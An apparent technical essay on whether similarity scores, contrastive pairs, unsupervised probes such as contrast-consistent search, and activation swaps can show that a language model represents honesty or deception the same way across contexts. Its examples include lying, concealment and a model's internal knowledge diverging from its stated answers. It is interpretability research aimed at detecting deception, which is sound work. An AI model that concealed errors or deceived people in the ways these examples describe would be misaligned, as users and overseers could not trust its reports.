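Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA is an average over a very large set of linear decoders. CKA is therefore related to probes, although neither it nor RSA uses labels.

Let $z$ be a target, meaning a list of $M$ numbers that a decoder should produce from the $M$ inputs. For honesty, it might contain $+1$ for each lie and $-1$ for each honest statement. A linear decoder with weights $w$ produces the readings $Xw$. Choose $w$ to maximise

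$$\frac{1}{M}\,z^\top Xw - \frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards readings that match the target, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^* = X^\top z/(Mb)$. If half the statements are lies, this vector points from the average honest activation to the average lying one, so it is a simple honesty direction. The readings are then

$$Xw^* = K_X z \quad\text{where}\quad K_X = \frac{1}{Mb}XX^\top$$

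The best decoder $v^*$ for the second set of activations likewise produces $K_Y z$. To see how far the two decoders agree, take the dot product of their readings, which is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$. Now average over random targets whose entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = I$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top K_X K_Y z\big] = \text{Tr}\big(K_X K_Y\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]\big) = \text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)$$

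Dividing this quantity by its values for each set of activations compared with itself, as when converting a covariance to a correlation, gives the formula for CKA. Other penalties give other scores. For example, penalising the size of the readings instead of the weights gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the activations, not only by rotations.

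The theorem is good news for CKA, because it gives a geometric score a meaning in terms of what later layers could read. But the average covers every possible way of labelling the inputs, and honesty is only one of them. Suppose the customer-service activations encode ten unrelated yes/no properties of the scenarios equally strongly, and the code-review activations encode nine of the same properties but not honesty. Then

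$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.95$$

Most researchers would call that very similar, yet no linear decoder could find honesty in the code-review activations. In practice the problem may be worse, because CKA gives more weight to properties that account for more of the variation in activations, and a scenario's subject matter may well change activations much more than its honesty does.

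Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement for the best and worst targets of length one. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X\big)$$

In the example above they are 1 and 0, a range wide enough to show that the average hides differences between targets. The eigenvalues alone don't show that the problem is honesty. The smallest one can never be above zero, because a target that gives every input the same number always scores zero on centred activations. To learn about honesty, we have to put the honesty labels into $z$ and compute the agreement for that target, which means the score now requires labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest using fixed targets like this to test specific hypotheses.

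Even with the honesty labels, CKA would miss the kind of reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 on "opposite day", though a transfer test would detect it. Suppose lies move activations one way in customer service and the opposite way in code review. Each context gets its own best decoder, so the code-review decoder has reversed weights and the two decoders agree perfectly.

Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA. If we scale the activations so that $K_X$ and $K_Y$ each have trace 1, Harvey and colleagues' result becomes

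$$\frac{P^4}{r} \le \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Xw^* - Yv^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{r}$$

where $r$ measures how many dimensions the difference between $K_X$ and $K_Y$ spreads over. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that decoders agree on average. The reverse holds only if $r$ is small, since many slight differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while barely affecting the average decoder. In the ten-property example, the Procrustes distance is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.41. That is less reassuring than a CKA of 0.95, but it still doesn't identify the missing property.

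### Similar for whom?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, generalise the link between geometry and decoding. They start from usable information, which is how much an activation $Z$ helps a restricted set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones, to predict a variable $T$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid Z)$$

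The first term is the lowest error that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without $Z$ as an input, and the second is the lowest error with it. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. They are representationally similar if the same holds for the task of reconstructing the whole input.

Reconstructing the input is the most demanding task, because the answer to any other task can be worked out from the input. Perfect representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity on every task, provided that applying one allowed predictor after another gives another allowed predictor. The reverse is false, because two networks can give the same answers while discarding different irrelevant details.

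Almudévar and Ortega tested these relationships on 58 image-classification networks with 12,459 comparisons between layers. To measure functional similarity, they used stitching, which trains a small map from one network's activations into the later layers of another and checks how much accuracy remains. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the chance of keeping at least 95% of the accuracy. But many pairs with low representational similarity also kept their accuracy, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar activations. Stitching also often worked in only one direction, so a single successful map does not show that two representations are equivalent.

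The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ strongly affects the result. Similarity was always at least as high with arbitrary linear maps and shifts as with rotations and rescaling, and higher with rotations and rescaling than with rotations alone. RSA and CKA closely tracked the scores for rotations and rescaling ($R^2$ of 0.912 and 0.937). If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition becomes useless for language models because all layers count as perfectly similar. This follows from Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, which implies that each layer's last-token activation almost surely determines the whole prompt.

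For two contexts in one model, the natural choice is to compare the representations directly, without a map between them. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the similarity is less than perfect. Almudévar and Ortega's practical score is the share of variance in one representation that the other can predict, so a representation can score 0.99 and still entirely lack a property that accounts for 1% of the variance. Their experiments covered only vision models without attention, so it remains an open question how closely CKA tracks usable information in language models.

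### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks can get near-perfect similarity scores and still work differently inside. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by changing how a network organises its neurons. They trained small image networks to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and gave half of them a training penalty that pushed each hidden neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared the ordinary networks with each other and with the penalised ones, using 20 random seeds per group.

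| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. The measure of neuron organisation treats each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of points. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance cannot detect much of this organisation, because a rotation can turn specialised neurons into mixed ones without changing any distance between inputs.

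The specialised networks also relied on more separate pathways for each digit. The robustness result is the most relevant to safety because the scores did not predict this difference in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The difference was small, at 3.6 percentage points on images that both groups mostly got wrong. Computing the scores on the blurred images might have revealed it.

In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a random 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum. A high score therefore doesn't show what most of the neurons are doing. When they picked neurons from only a few clusters, RSA and CKA stayed high, but the accuracy of a simple classifier at decoding labels sometimes fell sharply, in one case from 0.80 to 0.20.

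### Scores depend on the inputs

A similarity score describes two systems on a particular set of inputs. To see how much this matters, suppose that in both contexts the subject of a scenario affects activations strongly. Customer-service activations also encode honesty weakly, and code-review activations instead encode the length of the reply weakly. If the subject contributes ten times as much to $K_X$ and $K_Y$ as the weak properties do, and all three properties are unrelated, then

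$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10 \times 10}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99$$

If we keep only scenarios about refunds and their counterparts about one kind of bug, the subject no longer varies. Only the weak properties remain, and CKA falls to 0 even though the model is the same. A researcher studying honesty should therefore vary honesty and hold as much else as possible fixed.

Real networks may also give properties unequal weight for reasons unrelated to their importance. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, which found that a feature's complexity and when the network learned it both bias learned representations. If a model represents simple features more prominently, a score will mostly reflect things like topic and format rather than honesty, which is relatively complex because it depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes.

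Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from RSA, which they say may explain contradictory findings on whether deep networks represent images as primates do. Low scores can mislead too. Harvey and colleagues point to recurrent networks with different architectures that solved the same task with similar algorithms but had different geometries. So a low score between customer service and code review would not prove that the model handles honesty differently in the two.

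### Comparing whole sets of implementations

Nobody knows how high any of these scores must be for two representations to count as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes the best answer so far, which is to measure how much activations differ between networks with the same algorithm and use that as the baseline. The paper counts two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

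Its method, called Congruity, tests whether two models share an algorithm without requiring a description of it:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that have no causal effect on the task, so that each variant keeps the original's algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to another variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2. Do the same starting from model 2.
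4. Repeat with new variants.

If the models share an algorithm, a model's own variants should be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If its own variants are always closer, the score is 0. The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$, where $s$ is the number of times the model's own variant was at least as close over $n$ rounds of two comparisons each.

The first test used networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers hand-coded six such algorithms as transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The scores therefore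 separated both the individual algorithms and the broader families.

A second test used pretrained language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another, regardless of size. Average Congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high, and the paper gives no firm explanation.

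The third test is closest to a comparison of contexts, because it compares two tasks within GPT-2, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary text. Congruity between the tasks was 0.48 over all predicted tokens. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions, which depend more on meaning. This fits what the researchers expected, although they chose the groups of tokens by judgement.

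The paper also proves bounds in both directions. Let $d_{\text{alg}}$ be the distance between two algorithms, defined through their sets of implementations, and $d_{\text{rep}}$ the distance between two models' representations. Leaving out some technical assumptions,

$$\frac{d_{\text{rep}} - e}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{alg}} \;\le\; d_{\text{rep}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + e'$$

The terms $e$ and $e'$ combine approximation errors and any difference between the models' outputs. $L$ measures how much a small change in a circuit can change the representation. Each $\kappa$ measures how different two implementations of the same algorithm can be.

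The lower bound means that a large enough difference in representation proves a difference in algorithm. A small difference proves much less if the $\kappa$ terms are large, which happens when the description of the algorithm is so coarse that very different networks fit it. "Values honesty" is an extremely coarse description, unlike "sorts the list, then checks it", so similar activations would do little to establish that a model values honesty in both contexts.

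Congruity also requires a researcher to know which components matter for the task before making the variants, and nobody has identified those components for honesty in a large model. Its distance measure allows any linear map between the activations, which is too permissive for comparing one model in two contexts.

### From one number to shared concepts

A single score cannot identify what two representations have in common. Some researchers therefore first break activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and then compare the features. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, show that this comparison can mean several things. Let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ convert two systems' activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the same input into lists of features, and let $\psi_2^{-1}$ convert features back into the second system's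 activations. The two main properties are

$$\text{translation: } \psi_2^{-1}(\psi_1(x_1)) = x_2 \qquad\quad \text{concept consistency: } \psi_1(x_1) = \psi_2(x_2)$$

Translation requires only that one system's features are enough to reconstruct the other's activations. Concept consistency requires the same features to be active to the same degree, which is closer to what people mean by representing two things the same way. The two properties are equivalent if the autoencoders reconstruct activations perfectly and different lists of features never produce the same activation. Real sparse autoencoders don't fully meet these conditions, and Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for one property did not reliably produce the other.

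Both properties also have weaker versions that match only the overall distribution of activations or features, not individual inputs. Under these versions, a "deception" feature would be active equally often in customer service and in code review, but perhaps on scenarios that do not correspond. Dhimoila and colleagues found that, on real data, matching distributions alone failed to match individual inputs. Adding known pairs for as little as 1% of the data fixed this.

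## Can pairs of inputs replace labels?

Instead of naming a property, a researcher can train a map on activations using pairs of inputs that should count as the same. Well-chosen pairs can single out one property, whereas similarity scores average over everything that varies between inputs. But someone has to choose the pairs, and paired inputs usually share more than the property of interest.

### The contrastive objective

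Most methods of this kind minimise a version of InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Each training step uses an input called the anchor, a "positive" that should match it, and $K$ "negatives", usually other inputs picked at random. A map turns them into vectors $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-_1, \dots, z^-_K$. In the modern form, as in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the loss for one anchor is

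$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(z,z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(s(z,z^-_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in $s$. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from all the candidates. For example, if the positive has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and three negatives have 0.2 each, this probability is 38% at a temperature of 1 and over 99% at a temperature of 0.1. Training raises the probability by making the positive more similar to the anchor and the negatives less similar.

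Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal score for a candidate $x'$ with anchor $x$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x' \mid x)}{p(x')}$$

This is how much more often $x'$ occurs as the partner of $x$ than overall. The ideal score therefore depends only on how the researcher samples pairs and negatives.

Their speech experiments show the effect of both choices. The positives were later moments of the same recording, which share a speaker and some information about the words, and the learned vectors encoded both. A linear probe identified the speaker among 251 people with 97.4% accuracy, and the speech sound among 41 with 64.6%. When the negatives came only from other recordings by a mix of speakers, accuracy on speech sounds fell to 57.3%, probably because the voice alone was often enough to pick out the positive. Accuracy was 64.6% again when the negatives came from other recordings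 by the same speaker.

Pairs about honesty allow the same shortcut. Suppose each positive pair matches a support agent who hides a billing error with a programmer who hides a bug. If the negatives are random scenarios, a map can find the partner by using only the fact that both texts mention a mistake. The map has to use the concealment if the negatives include a programmer who admits the bug, since that text also mentions a mistake.

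### Choosing pairs means choosing what counts as the same

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, treat positive pairs as samples from an equivalence relation $x \sim x^+$. The relation sorts inputs into classes, and a function $M$ gives each class a number:

$$x \sim x^+ \iff M(x) = M(x^+)$$

$M(x)$ is effectively a label. Labels also define an equivalence relation, so criteria based on labels and criteria based on pairs can express the same distinctions. Pairs only require a person to decide whether two inputs belong together, whereas labels require deciding which category each input belongs to.

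In image recognition, researchers usually make positives automatically, by cropping, recolouring or otherwise altering an image. A person still chooses the alterations, and Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) note in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* that this choice implicitly defines which aspects of an image are content and which are style. For example, pairing every colour image with a greyscale copy treats colour as irrelevant, which is fine for telling dogs from giraffes but not for telling lemons from limes.

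Dubois and colleagues proved what an ideal representation must satisfy for linear probes to learn any task whose labels are constant within the classes. It must give equivalent inputs the same vector, a linear probe must be able to identify each class, and the vectors must span at least one dimension fewer than the number of classes. With such a representation and $n$ labelled examples, the worst-case expected error is

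$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}\right)^n$$

With 20 examples, this is 82% for 100 classes and 12% for ten. Broader classes therefore need fewer labels, which is a reason to alter images as strongly as possible without changing the labels that matter.

Pairing inputs can easily make too many of them equivalent. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, even if nobody would pair A and C directly. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that common brightness changes can turn any image completely black. A representation that ignored such changes perfectly would have to give every image the same vector.

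Real training tolerates imperfect pairs better, because it only makes positives similar rather than identical. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) assumes only that a label stays roughly the same across a positive pair, and shows that contrastive methods can then learn a representation with the best worst-case guarantee for such labels. The guarantee is of little use for honesty if the pairs often match a lie with something that is not quite a lie.

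A researcher could leave the language model unchanged and train a map on its activations to give matched scenarios from customer service and code review the same output. Success would be the same kind of evidence as a successful probe. The map would still need a transfer test on pairs from new contexts, and it wouldn't show that the model's later layers ignore the difference between the contexts.

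### How close do pairs come to labels?

Networks trained on altered images often group them by category, even without category labels. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) offer an explanation in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They compare a close variant of the InfoNCE loss with a version that uses labels to exclude negatives belonging to the anchor's class. The ordinary loss pushes the representation of one dog photo away from those of other dogs. The label-aware version removes this push but doesn't actively pull different dogs together.

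With many classes, few negatives belong to the anchor's class, so removing them changes little. For $C$ classes of equal size, Luthra and colleagues proved that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label-aware}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{label-aware}} + \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The last term is at most 0.07 for 100 classes and 0.60 for ten. For two classes, such as honest and dishonest, it is 2.13. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the ordinary loss can vary by at most 4, so the bound gives very little information about a yes/no property.

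The bound also holds for every way of dividing the data into equal classes, including a random one, so it can't explain why a network groups dogs with dogs rather than following an arbitrary division. Other factors must cause this grouping, such as the choice of alterations and the network's architecture.

Similar losses also don't guarantee equally useful representations. With 100 labelled examples per class, linear probes on CIFAR10, which has ten image classes, scored 86.3% for the ordinary network and 95.6% for the label-aware network. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, they scored 61.7% and 73.7%. The gap in accuracy didn't shrink with more classes, although the gap in loss did.

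Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) compared the representations themselves in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They proved lower bounds on the CKA and RSA between networks trained by the two methods from the same initial weights, on the same data in the same order. The bounds rise with the number of classes. The networks' weights can still drift far apart. The bounds are stronger evidence of similar representations than a small gap in loss, but CKA can be high even when one network fails to represent a property that the other represents.

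These results weaken the contrast between the two kinds of criterion for broad sets of categories, where training on pairs comes close to a procedure that uses labels. They don't show the same for honesty, because about half of randomly chosen negatives would have the same honesty label as the anchor.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt to do without labels in a trained language model, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs of texts that should get opposite readings. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find knowledge stored in a model even when the model's output is false. CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but CCS isn't given labels showing which.

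CCS trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. It minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave higher accuracy on the test set. This requires labels, but they also describe a way to choose using logical relations between statements.

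Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards certain answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. CCS probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than those trained on each dataset separately.

In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS still reached 83.8%. This gap suggests that the model's internal states tracked the correct answers better than its outputs did. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the outputs, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

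The argument for CCS is that few properties other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) refuted it in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes/no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

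So the loss is as low as it can be, whatever the property.

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at predicting whether a review was positive fell to chance. Many probes instead predicted the random word perfectly, and probes that differed only in their random starting values learned different things.

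A more realistic version added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether the final word repeated the one attributed to Alice. Either way, the probes weren't detecting the model's own judgement. Further consistency rules may not easily fix the problem, because a capable model needs to represent what other people believe, and those beliefs follow much the same rules as its own knowledge.

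The CCS loss may contribute little. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy by taking the differences between the paired activations and finding the direction in which they varied most. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler method and CCS agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Most of the information seems to come from the pairs, so the results depend on how the two inputs in each pair differ.

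### Mean differences and what contaminates them

The simplest way to get a direction from contrast pairs is to subtract and average:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$. If $x_i^+$ is an honest reply and $x_i^-$ a dishonest one to the same question, $v$ should point towards honesty. Subtraction removes whatever the two replies share. Differences that point in opposite directions in different pairs cancel out in the average, while every consistent difference stays in $v$.

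This method uses labels implicitly, because someone has to know which reply in each pair is honest to subtract in the right order. When honesty is the target, CKA's best decoder points in the same direction as the result of the subtraction.

The pairs in CCS show what happens when nobody supplies the order. As Burns and colleagues point out, their two texts differ in truth and also in ending with "Yes" or "No". Suppose the ending adds $\pm e$ to the activation and truth adds $\pm t$. With $y_i = 1$ if the right answer is yes and $-1$ if it is no, the difference for pair $i$ is

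$$h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-) = 2e + 2y_i t$$

If half the answers are yes, the truth terms cancel and the mean difference is $2e$, a direction for the word "Yes". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts and of the "No" texts from their respective groups before they train the probe. This removes $e$ and leaves the part that varies from pair to pair. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that once the most prominent difference is gone, the next most prominent may not be knowledge either.

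Subtracting group averages can't remove an unintended difference that always accompanies the intended one. Suppose honesty moves activations by 1 along one axis, politeness moves them by 2 along a perpendicular axis, and every honest reply in the pairs is also the politer one. Then the difference between the averages is $v = (1, 2)$. If new replies are scored by their dot product with $v$, a blunt honest reply at $(1, 0)$ scores 1 and a polite lie at $(0, 2)$ scores 4, so the lie scores as more honest. Adding $v$ to the activations would move them twice as far along the politeness axis as along the honesty axis.

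Held-out pairs written in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because the honest reply would still be the politer one. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help either. But if the honest reply is politer in only 60% of pairs, the politeness part of $v$ shrinks to $2 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.4$. The blunt honest reply then scores 1 and the polite lie 0.8, so the order is right by a small margin. At 50%, the politeness part is zero.

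### Crossing one property with another

Cox and Barker (2026) built this kind of balance into contrastive training, in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*. They used a speech synthesiser to make 32 voices each say 256 sentences, then trained a map with two outputs, one for the speaker and one for the content. Two recordings of the same voice saying different sentences were a positive pair for the speaker output and a negative pair for the content output.

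With WavLM, one of the three speech models tested, the error rate for judging whether two recordings had the same speaker fell from 38.7% on the original vectors to 24.7% on the speaker output. On the content output it was 42.5%, close to chance. But the speaker output still held much of the information about content. A classifier could recognise spoken keywords from it with 84.9% accuracy, compared with 93.0% from the content output. So even a fully crossed dataset did not completely separate the two properties. Crossing honesty with politeness would also be harder, because no synthesiser can vary each one separately.

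Contrastive training can also produce a similarity score. ContraSim (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) trains a small network on activations and then compares the network's outputs. When trained and tested on the same kind of data, it was 100% accurate at matching each layer of one model to the same layer of another. CKA scored between about 72% and 78%, and versions of ContraSim trained without negative examples scored below 20%.

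The comparison isn't quite fair to CKA, because ContraSim's positive training pairs were activations from the same layer of different models, which is also the relation the test measures. But the result shows that a score can be trained to detect a chosen relation. To compare two contexts, a researcher would have to choose that relation, and any flaw in the training pairs would affect the score.

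### Starting from the activations

Two other methods work in the reverse order. They first find inputs that have similar activations, and a person then tries to say what those inputs have in common.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) call the first method *InversionView*. For an input $x^q$ with activation $h(x^q)$, they define the set

$$B_\varepsilon = \{x : D(h(x), h(x^q)) \le \varepsilon\}$$

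where $D$ is a distance. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this set would almost always contain only $x^q$, since different prompts almost never share an activation. With a larger $\varepsilon$, it contains all the inputs that are nearly interchangeable at that point in the network. There are too many possible inputs to check, so Huang and colleagues train a second network to generate inputs from an activation. They run each one through the original model and keep those that fall within $\varepsilon$.

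One test used a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. At the letter after the bar, the activation encoded both the letter and its count. At the colon in the next layer, inputs with three "c"s or three "m"s had activations close to that of an input with three "g"s, so the activation still encoded the count but had largely lost the letter. Interventions on the network supported this account of how it counts. A researcher who probed only for the count would have found it at both positions and missed that inputs with different letters but the same count had become similar.

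Human judgement is still needed at the end, because a person has to recognise the concept. Huang and colleagues also adjusted $\varepsilon$ until they could read coherent concepts from the results. Honesty presents a further difficulty, because the activation for a lie in code review probably also encodes that the text is about code. Its near neighbours would then be other texts about code rather than lies to customers.

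Splitting the activation into parts could solve this, if one part held honesty and another the setting. Huang and Hahn (2025) look for such parts without labels in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the activations with a matrix $R$ and cuts the result into blocks. It then adjusts $R$ to bring each activation close to its nearest neighbour within each block:

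$$\min_R\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \min_{m \ne n}\ \text{dist}\big(\hat{h}_n^{(s)}, \hat{h}_m^{(s)}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat{h}_n = Rh_n$$

Here $\hat{h}_n^{(s)}$ is block $s$ of the rotated activation. The method assumes that the model stores information in something like variables, each with one value at a time. Suppose a text has one of three topics and one of two tones, each with varying strength. If a block contains only the topic, its points lie along three lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes topic and tone, the points spread over a plane and their neighbours are further away. During training, the method merges blocks that still carry too much information about each other.

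Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information that earlier work had located in the model, such as the previous word. They replaced one block at a time with its value from another input and measured whether a few blocks accounted for most of the effect on the output. The score averaged 0.71, on a scale from 0 (effect spread evenly across blocks) to nearly 1 (effect all in one block). The best alternative, which grouped features from a sparse autoencoder, averaged 0.56. However, the 0.71 comes from the settings that did best on these tests. The alternative also did better on the unadjusted measure for two of the five pieces of information.

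So the structure of the activations alone can reveal some of the model's variables. But the blocks had at least 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn expect variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller spaces. If a model stores honesty as a variable with two or three values, this version of the method would probably not separate it from other information.

### When to use pairs and when to use labels

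Pairs have an advantage when people can recognise a shared property but can't name it well. For example, a reviewer might notice that a model softens bad news in the same way for a customer and for a junior programmer. "Dishonest" would be too strong for either reply, and a new label such as "tactful" would also cover replies that hide nothing. The reviewer can still pair the two replies and use similar replies that differ in the relevant respect as negatives. Methods like InversionView can also find groupings that nobody had thought to look for, such as the letter counter representing inputs the same way even when their letters differ.

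The disadvantage is that an unnamed property is hard to test. A map may learn the replies' shared tone instead, and new pairs from the same reviewer may well repeat the flaw. A researcher who can name the property can look for cases where tone is a poor guide to it, such as polite lies and blunt truths. Honesty and harm have names, and people agree on many clear cases of each. For these properties, pairs can help to fit a direction or a map, but the researcher still needs labelled cases that separate the property from tone to check what the direction or map measures.

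## What does swapping activations between inputs show?

Swapping activations tests whether a network's later layers use what two activations have in common in the same way for both inputs. Probes, similarity scores and contrastive maps can find the common part without showing this. A researcher copies part of one input's activation into the other's, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as expected. The researcher therefore needs a hypothesis about how the network solves the task.

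### One swap, step by step

The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have also given to children and animals. The network receives four objects in two pairs. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables and compares them:

$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad y = [B_1 = B_2]$$

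The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that follows this algorithm. In its first layer, two neurons compare the first pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

Both are zero if the objects match, and one is positive if they differ, so together they hold $B_1$. The neurons $h_3$ and $h_4$ hold $B_2$ in the same way, and the later layers compare the two pairs of neurons.

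An interchange intervention on $B_1$ then works as follows:

1. Run a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 1). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". The first-layer activation is (0, 0, 0, 1).
2. Run a source input, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "no". The activation is (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. Copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and run the remaining layers.
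4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. $B_1$ is 0 from the source and $B_2$ is 0 from the base, so the algorithm's answer is "yes".

The network also outputs "yes". Both original answers were "no", so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer, which may be how Ding and Zhang's late-layer swap worked.

### From neurons to alignment maps

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matched interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues write this as

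$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and $\tau$ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables. In the example, $\tau$ maps $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 0)$ to $B_1 = 0$.

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. In experiments from 2024, Geiger and another team could not find separate groups of neurons for $B_1$ and $B_2$ in a network trained on the equality task, but they did find both variables after rotating the activations. An alignment map is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. If $\phi$ is a rotation $Q$, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the variable's coordinates and zeros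 elsewhere, the swap is

$$h_{\text{swap}} = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

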